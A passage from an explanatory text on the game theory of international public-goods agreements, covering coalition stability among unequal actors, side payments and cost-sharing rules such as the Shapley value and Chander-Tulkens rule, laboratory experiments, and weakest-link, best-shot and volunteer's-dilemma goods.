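This result is compatible with the proof by d'Aspremont and colleagues that identical firms can always form a stable cartel. Their proof adds one firm at a time until the next firm no longer wants to join. Because the firms are identical, if a newcomer wants to join, no existing member wants to leave the enlarged cartel. This doesn't follow when the actors are unequal. A would join B because doing so would raise A's payoff from 42 to 73.5, but B would then leave.

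### When inequality helps

An agreement can survive inequality. This happens, for example, if the valuations are still 6, 3 and 1 and A's costs are unchanged, but B's costs rise four times as steeply as A's and C's fifty times as steeply. In a full agreement, A then provides 10 units, B provides 2.5 and C provides 0.2. Their payoffs are 26.2, 25.6 and 11.7. Leaving would give them 24.5, 22.5 and 11.3, so all three stay. Together they provide 12.7 units, compared with 6.8 if they acted separately, and their joint payoff is 31 per cent higher.

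The agreement holds because the actors who care least have the least to do. In the original example, C can provide the good at the same cost as A, so an agreement that maximises the joint payoff gives C a third of the work. Here, B and C are poor at providing the good, so giving C more than a token share would be wasteful. But their inefficiency also lowers output, and even a full agreement produces less than half of the 30 units in the original example.

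Finus and McGinty gave an example in which a full agreement among ten actors is stable in the same way, without side payments. Two actors value the good at 43 and 41 per cent of the group's total, and the other eight at 2 per cent each. The agreement raises provision to 2.38 times and total payoff to 1.51 times their levels without cooperation.

The parameters are extreme, with the costs of each of the eight small actors rising about 1,250 times as steeply as those of the largest. The two large actors end up providing 99.7 per cent of the good, and they could achieve 72 per cent of the increase by cooperating only with each other. Most of the rest comes from the large actors providing more once they also take the small members' benefits into account. Stability is also delicate, since the large actor with the lower costs would gain by leaving if each large actor's valuation of the good were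 42 per cent of the total.

The pattern may not be common, either. Finus and McGinty expected the opposite for climate change, where industrialised countries tend to value emission cuts highly but find them expensive, and developing countries can often cut cheaply but give the problem less priority. When high valuations go with high costs, a stable agreement without side payments has fewer than three members. Finus and McGinty subtitled their 2015 working paper "Diversity Pays!" but changed this to "Diversity may pay!" when they published it in 2019.

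Actors may also disagree about whether they want more of the good. Ansink and Weikard describe a room where some people turn up the heating while others open the window. In their two-actor example, one side pays to raise the level of the good and the other pays to lower it, and their efforts cancel out. Both save their costs by agreeing to do nothing. Neither can gain by leaving the agreement, since this would only restart the contest.

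### Would the others really carry on?

The stability test assumes that when one member leaves, the rest keep cooperating. Finus and McGinty describe this as the weakest punishment a leaver could face, and for identical actors the limit of three members depends on this assumption. In a full agreement of ten, each member gets 50. A member that left would get 81.5 if the other nine kept cooperating, but only 9.5 if they disbanded.

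A threat to disband is hard to believe, because the nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on. But they might not be able to carry on, because each of them would also gain by leaving. If others left until only three members remained, the first to leave would end up with 15.5, and an actor that expected this would not leave. The usual test accounts for only one departure, so it may make large agreements appear more fragile than they are.

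By the same reasoning, B would stay in the full agreement but C would not. If B left, C would not stay with A. B would then get 25.5 instead of the 46.5 predicted by the test, and 25.5 is less than the 40 it already has. A collapse would not deter C from leaving, because C does better with no agreement. Theories built on the core, the set of divisions from which no actor or subgroup could do better by breaking away, usually assume that the remaining members do disband.

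Other changes to the rules make less difference. The game lets anyone join. If members could refuse newcomers, C might well want to keep A out of an agreement with B, since A's arrival would lower C's payoff from 6 to −20, but C does not want to be in that agreement anyway. Timing matters more. If members commit before outsiders choose, and each country does less when others do more, stable climate agreements are larger. In *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021) found that Barrett's paradox still holds, except when cutting emissions and adapting to climate change reinforce each other, a case they thought the evidence did not support.

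Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009) reports a laboratory experiment on how people respond when somebody stays out. The 164 participants were in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, each person received 20 points to keep or contribute, and each point contributed returned either 0.4 or 0.65 points to everyone in the group. In some groups, people could first volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered and then voted on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against was enough to stop it.

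With a return of 0.4, an organisation of three gives each member about 23 points and the free rider 44, while everyone keeps 20 if nobody contributes. Three volunteers who cared only about their own points would therefore go ahead, and the fourth person would do best to stay out. In the experiment, groups with three volunteers went ahead only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when all four had volunteered. Of the organisations that did form, 83 per cent included everyone. With a return of 0.65, where two members would have been enough to make an organisation worthwhile, 68 per cent of those that formed included everyone.

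So people were willing to lose points rather than let somebody free-ride, which made staying out much less attractive. By a rough calculation from the average results, if the return was 0.4 and a person's three partners had all volunteered, that person could expect about 27 or 28 points by staying out and 29 by joining.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of earning less than the free rider. This is plausible, but the groups stayed together, so people could also have refused in order to make the fourth person join in the next round. People can act on either motive only if they can block an organisation that would benefit them. In Kolstad's model, by contrast, social motives make the stable agreement smaller. People also care about fairness and the group's total payoff, so they are willing to contribute in smaller agreements, and a member can leave a larger agreement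 without causing it to collapse.

The chance to form an organisation more than doubled average contributions at the lower return, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. At the higher return, contributions averaged 14.1 points with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over all rounds, an organisation formed only 43 per cent of the time at the lower return and 61 per cent at the higher one, though more often as people gained experience. When refusals prevented one from forming at the higher return, people contributed 8.5 points, less than the 12.4 in groups that never had the option.

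### Asking less of the members

The model also assumes that members maximise their joint payoff. Finus and McGinty trace the idea of agreements that settle for less to Michael Hoel's work in 1992. If members have less to do, they save less by leaving. They may also share the gains more evenly if they all accept the same reduction, even though this costs more in total than giving most of the work to the cheapest providers. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, observed that some real treaties have more members and achieve more than the standard models predict.

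Suppose that members of an agreement between identical actors contribute only a fraction α of what would maximise their joint payoff. Working through the stability condition again gives a maximum size of

m ≤ (2 + √(3 − 2α)) / α.

The limit is three members with α = 1, as before, and six with α = ½. Each of the six contributes 3 units, the same as each member of the full-effort agreement of three. Among ten actors, the total contribution therefore rises from 16 units to 22, and the joint payoff from 143 to 191.

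Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, researchers at the Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim, tested this idea in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. They compared five sets of rules, with 100 students for each. The students played in groups of ten for ten rounds that counted, and costs rose as they do in the model. A student deciding alone would earn the most by contributing 5, but the group would do best if everyone contributed 50.

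| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, everyone decides alone | – | 12.3 |
| Members must maximise their joint payoff | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Members must contribute half as much as that | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Members each propose a minimum and the smallest one binds them all | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| The same, but all ten must take part | 10 | 22.1 |

When members had to maximise their joint payoff, membership averaged close to the predicted three. Halving the obligation should have doubled membership, but it did not increase, and contributions fell.

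Letting the members choose their own minimum worked better. They could see how many others had joined before they committed themselves, so joining carried little risk. They then contributed on average 83 per cent of what would have maximised their joint payoff, and less in larger agreements. For each size of agreement, they chose a minimum close to the one that, in theory, would keep members from leaving. The students seem to have made the theory's recommended compromise when they could choose it themselves, but not when the experimenters imposed it.

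The evidence that these rules raise contributions is weaker than the averages suggest. There were only ten groups for each rule, and both minimum rules beat separate decisions only at the 10 per cent level of significance. When everyone had to take part, some groups came close to the best possible result, while in others a few students kept proposing low minimums. When students decided separately, their contributions started well above 5 and declined, so in the last five rounds the agreement that maximised members' joint payoff did better than no agreement.

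All the students had the same costs and benefits, which matters a great deal to whether a common minimum helps. A, B and C are unequal and would gain nothing from one. C would propose a minimum of 1 unit, which it already provides, because any higher minimum would cost it more than it gained from the others' extra units. Even without C, B would propose no more than the 3 units it usually provides.

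A common percentage would work better for them. Suppose each proposes a percentage by which all three must raise their contributions above what they would give alone, and the smallest proposal is binding. A would propose 67 per cent, B 233 per cent and C 900 per cent. A's proposal is the smallest, so the three provide 10, 5 and 1.67 units. Their payoffs are 50, 37.5 and 15.3, all higher than the 42, 25.5 and 9.5 they would get without an agreement.

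This agreement is also stable, but only barely. If one actor left and the other two chose a new percentage in the same way, A would get 50 by leaving, B 29 and C 14. B and C therefore stay, and A is indifferent. These exit payoffs are lower than the 66, 46.5 and 18.5 of the original example because the remaining members are less ambitious too. The three achieve about 35 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation without side payments. But they would have to agree on what each would have contributed alone, and each could reduce its obligation by understating that amount.

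### Sharing the bill but not fixing the contributions

An agreement can also commit its members only to splitting the cost, leaving each free to choose how much to contribute. Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2024), in *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, tested this with 48 students in groups of four that changed each round. Each student could contribute between 5 and 20 units, and each unit returned 0.4 to everyone in the group. Those who joined a partnership split the total cost of their contributions equally.

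Sharing the cost lowers the price each member pays for an extra unit, as with NATO's infrastructure. In a partnership of three, each member pays a third of a unit's cost and gets 0.4 back, so each should contribute as much as possible. In a partnership of two, each pays half, which is more than the 0.4 they get back, so each should contribute the minimum. In theory, exactly three of the four students join and the fourth free-rides.

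The students formed partnerships in 75 per cent of cases, but only a third of these had three members. No student submitted the plan for joining that would have maximised their own income. Overall, they were much more willing to join than the theory predicts. Partners contributed about 15 units whether there were two, three or four of them, although those in pairs lost money on every unit above 5. Outsiders and students in groups without a partnership contributed between 6.5 and 8 units.

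The cost-sharing rule cannot explain why pairs contributed so much. Buso and colleagues suggest that people who like to cooperate were more likely to join, and the students who were most willing to join did contribute more. The experiment had no comparison groups without the option of a partnership, so it can't separate the rule's effect from the effect of who chose it. But contributions held steady over the twelve rounds, whereas they usually decline in ordinary public goods experiments.

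All three experiments on joining gave every participant the same costs and benefits. Kolle (2014), in *Heterogeneity and Cooperation*, studied unequal groups, but participants could not join or leave an agreement. Groups whose members valued the good differently cooperated less than equal groups and were less successful at using punishment to enforce cooperation. Differences in how well members could provide the good instead made contributions higher and more stable, according to a summary by the University of Nottingham (2015). One would expect the harm from unequal valuations for A, B and C, given the theory. The benefit from unequal abilities is more surprising, because in Finus and McGinty's model differences in cost alone also make agreements smaller.

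## Side payments and rules for dividing the cost

Without side payments, A, B and C cannot sustain any agreement. But A gains so much from full agreement that it could pay B and C part of its gain to stay. Full agreement then depends on whether the three together gain enough to keep everyone in.

To stay, each member must end up with at least its exit payoff, which is 66 for A, 46.5 for B and 18.5 for C. Side payments only move money from one member to another, so they can hold an agreement together only if

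sum of the members' payoffs ≥ sum of their exit payoffs.

The three get 150 between them and their exit payoffs add up to 131. They pass the test with a surplus of 19.

### Exit payoff plus a share of the surplus

The members can apply this result by giving each member its exit payoff and then dividing the surplus. If they divide it equally, each gets an extra 6.3, which brings the payoffs to 72.3 for A, 52.8 for B and 24.8 for C. A would have had 130 without side payments, so it pays out 57.7, about 13 to B and 45 to C. C spends 50 on its 10 units, and A's payment covers nine-tenths of that. Counting side payments, A bears 108 of the total cost of 150, B bears 37 and C bears 5.

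The three could also divide the surplus unequally. A could keep all 19 and pay out only 45, or give it all away and pay 64. Nobody has a reason to leave if the payment is anywhere in between, so the test shows whether an agreement can hold, but the three could still bargain hard over the terms.

According to Finus and McGinty, three groups of researchers arrived at this rule independently between 2004 and 2009. One group, Johan Eyckmans and Michael Finus, called it an "almost ideal sharing scheme". They showed that, under fairly general conditions, it stabilises whichever agreement has the highest total payoff among those that pass the test. McGinty, Milam and Gelves (2012) studied the rule in a laboratory experiment in *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision*. An experimenter normally knows how much each participant values the good and can hand over the money, but firms and governments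 lack both advantages.

### Why unequal valuations help

When three actors have equal costs, the surplus is half the sum of the squared differences between their valuations. For A, B and C that is

½ × [(6 − 3)² + (6 − 1)² + (3 − 1)²] = 19.

Three identical actors have a surplus of zero, which is why they could only just sustain an agreement in the previous section. Any inequality in valuations makes the surplus positive, so three actors can always sustain an agreement if they can pay one another. Without such payments, inequality broke up the agreement between A, B and C.

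Finus and McGinty explain this by who benefits from each kind of gain. Members of an agreement provide more of the good because they take one another's benefits into account, but a member who leaves still enjoys much of the increase. Members also save money by moving work to whoever can do it most cheaply, and only members share that saving. Acting alone, A pays 6 for its last unit and C pays 1, so C could do some of A's work for less. If each did a third, the three could provide the same 10 units for 16.7 instead of 23. If they all valued the good equally, their marginal costs would already be equal without an agreement, even if some of them were much better at providing it, and moving work would save nothing.

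For larger groups with equal costs, the test depends on how concentrated the valuations are. The Herfindahl index, which American competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, measures this. To calculate it, square each member's share of the total valuation and add up the squares. An agreement of m members passes the test if

Herfindahl index ≥ (m − 2) / (2m − 3).

A, B and C have an index of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is above the threshold of one third for three members. The threshold is 0.40 for four members, 0.47 for ten and 0.49 for twenty, and it approaches one half as the group grows. A group of ten therefore needs one very dominant member. If the other nine value the good equally, that member must account for about 68 per cent of the total valuation. Ten identical actors have an index of only 0.1, so side payments do not raise their limit of three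 members.

A single newcomer can make full agreement impossible. Suppose a fourth actor, D, has the same valuation and costs as C. The index falls to 0.39, just under the threshold. Full agreement would give the four actors 242, but their exit payoffs add up to 245.5, so no division can keep them all in. Any three of them could still sustain an agreement. If A, B and C did so without D, the four would have a joint payoff of 190.5, much better than the 97.5 they would get by acting separately, but about a third of the possible gain would be lost.

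The index works only when costs are equal. But if one actor has 65 per cent of the total valuation and another has 30 per cent, Finus and McGinty's condition holds whatever the costs are and however many others share the remaining 5 per cent. All these results assume that each unit is worth as much as the one before. Finus and McGinty believe that inequality can help under other assumptions too, but they did not prove it.

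Finus and McGinty expected that in climate policy, those who value emission cuts highly would also face high costs of making them. Side payments should bring the largest gains in this case, because those who want cuts can pay those who can make them cheaply. Finus and McGinty therefore urged negotiators to concentrate more on compensation.

### The core and what a leaver expects

The surplus test considers one member leaving alone, but A and B might also leave together, or B and C might. The core contains only the divisions under which no member or group would do better by leaving. Calculating it requires knowing how much each possible group could get for itself, which, with a public good, depends on how everyone else responds.

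The table shows what each actor would get by leaving the full agreement if the other two reacted in different ways.

| Reaction of the other two | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stop contributing altogether | 18 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 23 |
| They split up and each contributes for itself | 42 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 77 |
| They carry on together | 66 | 46.5 | 18.5 | 131 |

Early work on the core often assumed that outsiders would react as harshly as possible to a group that broke away. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler used an extreme version of this assumption in a 1989 study of acid rain and concluded that the core was useless, because it contained every efficient outcome. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, objected that outsiders have no reason to hurt themselves to hurt the group. They assumed instead that when some members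 break away, the rest split up and each does what is best for itself. The gamma-core consists of the divisions that no group can improve on by breaking away under this assumption.

For A, B and C, a division of the 150 is in the gamma-core if it meets two sets of conditions:

- A gets at least 42, B at least 25.5 and C at least 9.5.
- A and B together get at least 90, A and C at least 70, and B and C at least 40.

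This allows A a payoff anywhere from 42 to 110, B from 25.5 to 80, and C from 9.5 to 60.

Chander and Tulkens proved that, for any number of actors, the gamma-core always contains at least one division if each unit of the good is worth as much as the last. For ten identical actors, the equal division of 50 each is in the gamma-core, because even a group of nine that broke away would get only 41.5 each. Economists who conclude that only three of the ten will cooperate use the same payoffs and differ only in assuming that the others keep cooperating after someone leaves.

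If the others do carry on, the core shrinks and may be empty. With A, B and C, it still contains the divisions that pass the surplus test, but adding D makes it empty.

Furusawa and Konishi (2011), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, proposed an intermediate solution, the "free-riding-proof core". It contains divisions that survive both a subgroup reorganising itself and a single member leaving while the others carry on. Not everyone has to take part. Some such division always exists, but it usually falls short of the best outcome for everyone because somebody stays out. As they replicated their economy to make it larger, the amount of the good fell towards zero.

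They also found that the actor who stays out may be the one who values the good most. The example with D shows how this can happen under the ordinary stability test. B, C and D could sustain an agreement without A, and A would then get 108. The most A could get in an agreement with two of the others is 91. A would therefore like the others to go ahead without it, but they would also like to leave the work to A. The theory does not predict who will give in.

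### Three more ways to divide the cost

People negotiating over a shared cost are much more likely to propose a principle that sounds fair than to start from exit payoffs. One such principle is equal shares, which several oil companies adopted for a joint spill-response company. Equal shares would leave A, B and C with their original 130, 40 and −20, so C would refuse. Three other principles do better.

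**Costs in proportion to benefits.** A receives 60 per cent of the benefits, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. If they split the total cost of 150 the same way, A pays 90, B 45 and C 15. Since the benefits are twice the costs, these are also their net payoffs. Economists call such percentages Lindahl shares, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. The members may argue about the percentages, but once these are fixed, they all want the same amount of the good. If three equally good providers share the work, Q units cost Q²/6. A pays 60 per cent of that and gains 6 per unit, so it does best at Q = 30. B and C, paying 30 and 10 per cent, also do best at 30.

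**The Chander-Tulkens rule.** Each actor keeps what it would have had with no agreement, and the members divide the gain of 73 in proportion to their valuations. A gets 42 + 43.8 = 85.8, B gets 25.5 + 21.9 = 47.4 and C gets 9.5 + 7.3 = 16.8. Each actor still pays for what it would have provided alone, and they share only the additional cost by fixed percentages, much as NATO's members do with infrastructure. C does better than under proportional shares because it starts from such a small contribution.

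Chander and Tulkens used this division to prove that the gamma-core is not empty. Suppose A and B break away from C. They get 90 between them, and C gets 18.5. If all three then moved to full agreement and divided the extra 41.5 in proportion to their valuations, C would end up with 22.65, which is more than the 16.8 it gets under the rule. Since the total is 150 in both cases, A and B would end up with less than the rule gives them, 127.35 instead of 133.2. They had even less before moving to full agreement, so breaking away leaves them worse off than the rule does. The same argument works for any group, because those left outside always benefit when others cooperate. If extra units become less valuable as the total rises, the proof needs a further condition, for example that valuations do not fall too much on the way to the best outcome.

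**The Shapley value.** Here each actor gets the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the actors could join. The calculation uses what each group could get if everyone outside it acted separately, as in the gamma-core. The three can join in six orders. C adds 9.5 if it comes first, 28 if it joins A, 14.5 if it joins B and 60 if it comes last. It is first in two of the orders and last in two, so its average is

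(2 × 9.5 + 28 + 14.5 + 2 × 60) / 6 = 30.25.

The same method gives A 71.5 and B 48.25. C cares little about the good but does well because the others need it as a cheap provider. A pays C 50.25, slightly more than C's entire cost of 50.

| Division | A | B | C | A pays out | Who would leave if the others carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit payoff plus equal share of surplus | 72.3 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 57.7 | Nobody |
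| Costs in proportion to benefits | 90 | 45 | 15 | 40 | B and C |
| Chander-Tulkens rule | 85.8 | 47.4 | 16.8 | 44.2 | C |
| Shapley value | 71.5 | 48.25 | 30.25 | 58.5 | Nobody |

All four divisions give every actor more than it would get with no agreement, and all four are in the gamma-core. If the whole agreement ended whenever somebody left, any of the four would keep every actor in. If the others carried on, B and C would leave under proportional shares, and C would leave under the Chander-Tulkens rule. The Shapley value happens to keep every actor in here, but its formula doesn't take account of exit payoffs.

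Choosing between the rules also means choosing whom to favour. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, acknowledged that their own rule favours those who want the good over those who do the work. Under it, an actor that did not value the good at all would only recover its costs. They also objected that a rule based on exit payoffs rewards free riding. The objection has some merit, since that rule raises C's payoff to 2.6 times what C would have alone and A's only to 1.7 times, but an actor with a good alternative still has it even if others call it unfair.

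### Would the others really dissolve the agreement?

Scott Barrett did not find the threat to dissolve credible. His paradox of cooperation assumes that when one member leaves, the others carry on. Chander and Tulkens replied that tolerating a departure is sensible only if the leaver is unimportant. If the leaver is an important provider or pays a large part of the cost, they argued, the remaining members lose so much that they do better to threaten to break up, which should stop it from leaving. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) had supported this with a theory in which groups can merge and break apart freely and care only about the final outcome.

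C is important in this sense, even though it values the good least. If it leaves, output falls from 30 units to 19, and the joint payoff of all three falls from 150 to 108.5. A and B would still get 90 between them if they stayed together, but only 67.5 if they split up, so they would lose 22.5 by carrying out their threat to split. That would be worthwhile only if it brought C back, which would give them 133.2 under the Chander-Tulkens rule. C may suspect that A and B will give up before it does. The threat is doubtful unless A and B have some way to commit themselves, or the future is long enough to make a temporary loss worthwhile.

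Side payments also weaken the three-way agreement, because they help two members carry on without the third, so a member that leaves has less to fear. Without them, B had reason to fear that if it left, C would not stay with A and the whole agreement would collapse. With them, A can keep C by paying it 17 or more, and A would still be better off than alone. Each of the other pairs could hold together in the same way.

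In this example, A does not need to rely on the threat. It could offer B 46.5 and C 18.5, just enough to keep them in regardless of what the others would do, and keep 85 for itself, only 0.8 less than it gets under the Chander-Tulkens rule. When D is included, no such offer exists, so the four must either make the threat believable or accept that at least one of them will stay out.

### Making sure that the money arrives

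Nobody can enforce a side payment any more than they can enforce the contributions, so whoever acts first takes a risk. Suppose the members agree that each gets its exit payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. If A pays C its 44.8 in advance, C could take the money, provide only the 1 unit it wants for itself and end up with 65.3 instead of 24.8. If C contributes first and A then refuses to pay, C is left with −20.

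The members can reduce this risk by paying in small instalments as the work proceeds, so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating. They can also attach the payment to a trade. Chander and Tulkens pointed out that a climate treaty can divide the cost in the same way with tradable emission permits as with side payments, if each country receives the right number of permits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 specified no payments between countries, but its emission allowances could serve the same purpose.

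Something similar would work for A, B and C. Suppose the agreement obliges A to provide 15.8 units, B 8.7 and C 5.5, and lets them pay each other to do the work. The last unit each provides should cost 10, so they trade at a price of 10. Each provides 10 units, and B and C sell A the units they provide beyond their obligations. A pays them 57.7 in total, as before, but now pays for units they have delivered. This makes the payments safer, but the agreement is still not enforceable, because A could decide not to meet its obligation.

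### When actors can understate what the good is worth to them

The rules so far all assume that everyone knows how much each actor values the good. If the only evidence is what the actors say, they have a reason to understate that value. Chander and Tulkens distinguish this kind of free riding, which the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1954, from refusing to take part. An actor can join an agreement, keep every promise and still free-ride by claiming to value the good less than it does.

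Suppose C falsely claims that the good is worth nothing to it, and the others believe this. The members then aim for 27 units instead of 30. If they divide costs in proportion to benefits, C loses 3 in benefits but saves the 15 it would have paid, so its payoff rises from 15 to 27. The joint payoff falls only from 150 to 148.5, so C gains at the expense of A and B. Under the other three divisions, the same lie would raise C's payoff by between 10 and 14. Chander and Tulkens admitted that their rule is vulnerable to members understating their benefits. They said the exit-payoff rule has the same problem, because the others have to know a potential leaver's preferences to work out how much to offer it.

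If all three choose their claims strategically under proportional shares, B and C both claim that the good is worth nothing to them, and A does best to tell the truth. A then pays the whole cost of 54 for 18 units, as Big Atlantis would, and the payoffs are 54 for A, 54 for B and 18 for C. The false claims defeat the intended division of the cost but do much less damage to the total gain. All three are still better off than with no agreement, and they achieve about two-thirds of the possible gain because A can pay B and C to do part of the work.

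Cutting the link between what actors say and what they pay gives them a reason to exaggerate how much they want the good, and the group then provides too much. From the 1970s onwards, economists designed rules under which self-interested people provide the efficient amount. Furusawa and Konishi point out that these economists assumed everyone would take part. A government can impose such a rule on its taxpayers, but a firm or country that expects to lose from it can stay out. In the 2008 version of their paper, Furusawa and Konishi also cite work by Michel Le Breton and François Salanié, who found that private information about preferences can make joint funding inefficient even when each interest has only one representative, which rules out free riding within that interest.

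Members can avoid asking one another how much they value the good by dividing the cost with a formula based on something they can check, such as national income. But income may be a poor guide to how much a country values the good, as Lithuania and Spain show for defence. A member asked to pay more than the good is worth to it may then leave, even though a better division would have kept it in.

Actors' behavior before the negotiations is more informative. In the running example, anyone who knows the actors' costs can work out their valuations exactly from A's 6 units, B's 3 and C's 1. But an actor that expects its past contributions to determine its future share has a reason to contribute less before the talks begin. If C gave up its single unit for a while, it would lose a benefit of 1 but save half of that, for a net loss of only 0.5. It could then gain 10 or more in every later period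 by passing for an actor that doesn't care.

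## How separate efforts combine into a common level of safety

So far, one unit of the good has been worth the same to the group no matter who provided it. Many kinds of safety don't work like this. If neighbouring towns each build part of a dyke, the flood comes in over the lowest part, however high the rest is.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three types of goods in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), using dykes as an example. They were goods for which contributions add up, weakest-link goods and best-shot goods. Other economists have added a fourth type, threshold goods.

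- If a good adds up, its level is the sum of all contributions. Every country that gives up chemicals that damage the ozone layer reduces everyone's exposure to ultraviolet radiation.
- The level of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution. An epidemic can keep spreading from the country that does least to contain it.
- The level of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution. If one country can deflect an asteroid, a second, weaker attempt adds nothing.
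- A threshold good exists only if total contributions reach a fixed cost. Half a shelter over a wrecked nuclear reactor confines very little.

The same aim can belong to more than one category. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, give the example of protecting a species, which is a weakest-link good if the animals need habitat in several countries but a best-shot good if one well-kept reserve is enough.

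The table applies three of these rules to A, B and C, with the same valuations (6, 3 and 1) and costs as before.

| How efforts combine | Level with no agreement | Joint payoff | Best level for the three | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 10 | 77 | 30 | 150 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 8.5 | 3.33 | 16.7 |
| Best shot | 6 | 42 | 10 | 50 |

Without an agreement, the three powers get about half of the best joint payoff if safety depends on the sum of their efforts or on the smallest effort (the weakest link). They get 84 per cent of it if safety depends on the largest effort (a best-shot good), because A cares enough to do most of what the group needs.

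### When the smallest effort sets the level

With a weakest-link good, A would like a level of 6, B a level of 3 and C a level of 1. C will not go above 1, and anything A and B provided beyond that would cost them money without making anyone safer. So all three provide 1 unit, and their payoffs are 5.5, 2.5 and 0.5.

All three do the same amount here, so nobody free-rides in the usual sense. If they valued the good equally, at 3⅓ each, they would all choose the best level of 3.33 without any agreement. Even identical actors provide too little, however, when the level of the good is the sum of their contributions.

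The powers could still get stuck at a lower level. If everyone expects the others to provide half a unit, nobody gains by providing more. In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (2016), Caparrós and Finus assume that actors settle on the highest level they all accept. They also cite experiments in which small groups sometimes reached that level, while larger groups tended to end up lower.

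One more unit is still worth 10 to the group, but all three now have to provide it, so it costs 3Q, where Q is the level. The best level is therefore 3.33. At that level, each spends 5.6, and the payoffs are 14.4 for A, 4.4 for B and −2.2 for C, or 16.7 in total.

The exit payoffs follow from what the other two would do:

- If A left, B and C would aim for 2 units, and A would match them and get 12 − 2 = 10.
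- If B left, A and C would aim for 3.5 units, but B would stop at 3 and get 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.
- If C left, A and B would like 4.5 units, but C would stop at 1 and get 0.5.

These add up to 15, so the agreement passes the surplus test with 1.7 to spare. Without side payments, C would leave, and so would B, by a narrow margin. A can keep both by paying them about 2.8 in total, nearly all of it to C, and would still gain if it paid as much as 4.4.

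When efforts add up, C can leave and still enjoy the 18 units that A and B go on providing. With a weakest-link good, C's departure brings the level back to 1, leaving C no better off than if there had never been an agreement. This helps larger groups reach full agreement. Adding D, a copy of C, made full agreement impossible when efforts added up, but with a weakest-link good the four would together get 15.1, more than their combined exit payoffs of 14.1.

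Caparrós and Finus proved that when actors are unequal and there are no side payments, no agreement that raises the common level is stable. Such an agreement must include the least interested actor, who is better off without it. An agreement between A and B alone would achieve nothing. With side payments, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the level, although it may not include everyone.

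Whether every actor can be part of the agreement depends on how the actors differ. According to Caparrós and Finus, the most favourable case is when one actor wants much more safety than the others, who all want similar levels slightly below the agreed one. The table shows four groups of actors. In each group, the valuations add up to 10, the best level of safety is 3.33, and the best joint payoff is 16.7.

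| Valuations | Level with no agreement | Gain from full agreement | Surplus over exit payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 1 | 8.2 | −1.0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓ | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |

When two actors are equally keen, each has less reason to stay because its payoff from leaving is high: the other would still spend C to do more. An actor much keener than the rest has more reason to stay, since nobody else would contribute as much in its place.

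Replacing valuations of 6, 3 and 1 with 6, 2 and 2 makes the agreement more secure but cuts the gain by two-thirds, because the weakest actor would already do twice as much on its own. Caparrós and Finus also see Barrett's paradox of cooperation here, since the differences that best hold an agreement together can leave it little to achieve. This isn't always so, because going from 4.5, 4.5 and 1 to 6, 3 and 1 makes the agreement stable without reducing the gain. The gain falls when the weakest member is willing to do more on its own, which isn't bad for safety.

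The keen actors can also help the weakest one directly, for example by lending it engineers or by inspecting its facilities, as nuclear operators inspect one another's. Caparrós and Finus leave such help out of their model because it largely turns a weakest-link good into one where contributions add up. Direct help may be more practical than cash, since the donor can see what it is paying for, but it again tempts each actor to leave the helping to others.

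### When one volunteer is enough

With a best-shot good, A provides 6 units at a cost of 18, B provides nothing, and each ends up with 18. A would be equally well off if it did nothing and B provided 3 units, so even with such unequal actors it isn't certain who will act.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simpler version in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several firms face the same security flaw, and any of them can develop a fix that protects them all. The fix is worth 100 to each firm and costs 20 to develop. Each firm would rather pay 20 than go without the fix, but would prefer that another firm pay.

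If the firms can't communicate and all behave alike, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting. Let x be the probability that a firm waits. If there are n firms, a firm that waits loses 100 when the other n − 1 also wait, so

100 × xⁿ⁻¹ = 20.

With two firms, each waits 20 per cent of the time, so the chance that nobody acts is 0.2², or 4 per cent. With ten firms, each waits 84 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 17 per cent. Adding firms therefore makes the fix less likely, even though any one of them could provide it.

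In 1998 Jeroen Weesie and Axel Franzen examined what happens if the volunteers split the cost. A firm that acts then expects to pay less than 20, because others may act too. The condition becomes

100 × xⁿ⁻¹ = 20 × (1 − xⁿ) / (n(1 − x)),

where the right-hand side is the average share that a volunteer pays.

| Number of firms | Chance that nobody acts if each volunteer pays in full | If volunteers split the cost |
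|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 9% | 3% |
| 10 | 17% | 6% |

Splitting the cost also prevents several firms from each paying for the same work. With three firms, each firm's expected payoff rises from 80 to about 91. But a firm that waits still pays nothing, so some risk remains. The firms could remove that risk by naming one of them to do the work and setting each firm's share of the cost beforehand.

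When the actors are unequal, this calculation has the strange implication that the one with the higher cost acts more often. If the fix costs one firm 10 and another 40, both are indifferent between acting and waiting only when the firm with the higher cost acts 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. People don't behave like this. In an experiment that Diekmann published in 1993, those with a better ratio of benefit to cost volunteered more often. In a small and visibly unequal group, everyone can usually guess who will act, which makes failure less likely but leaves that actor to bear the cost.

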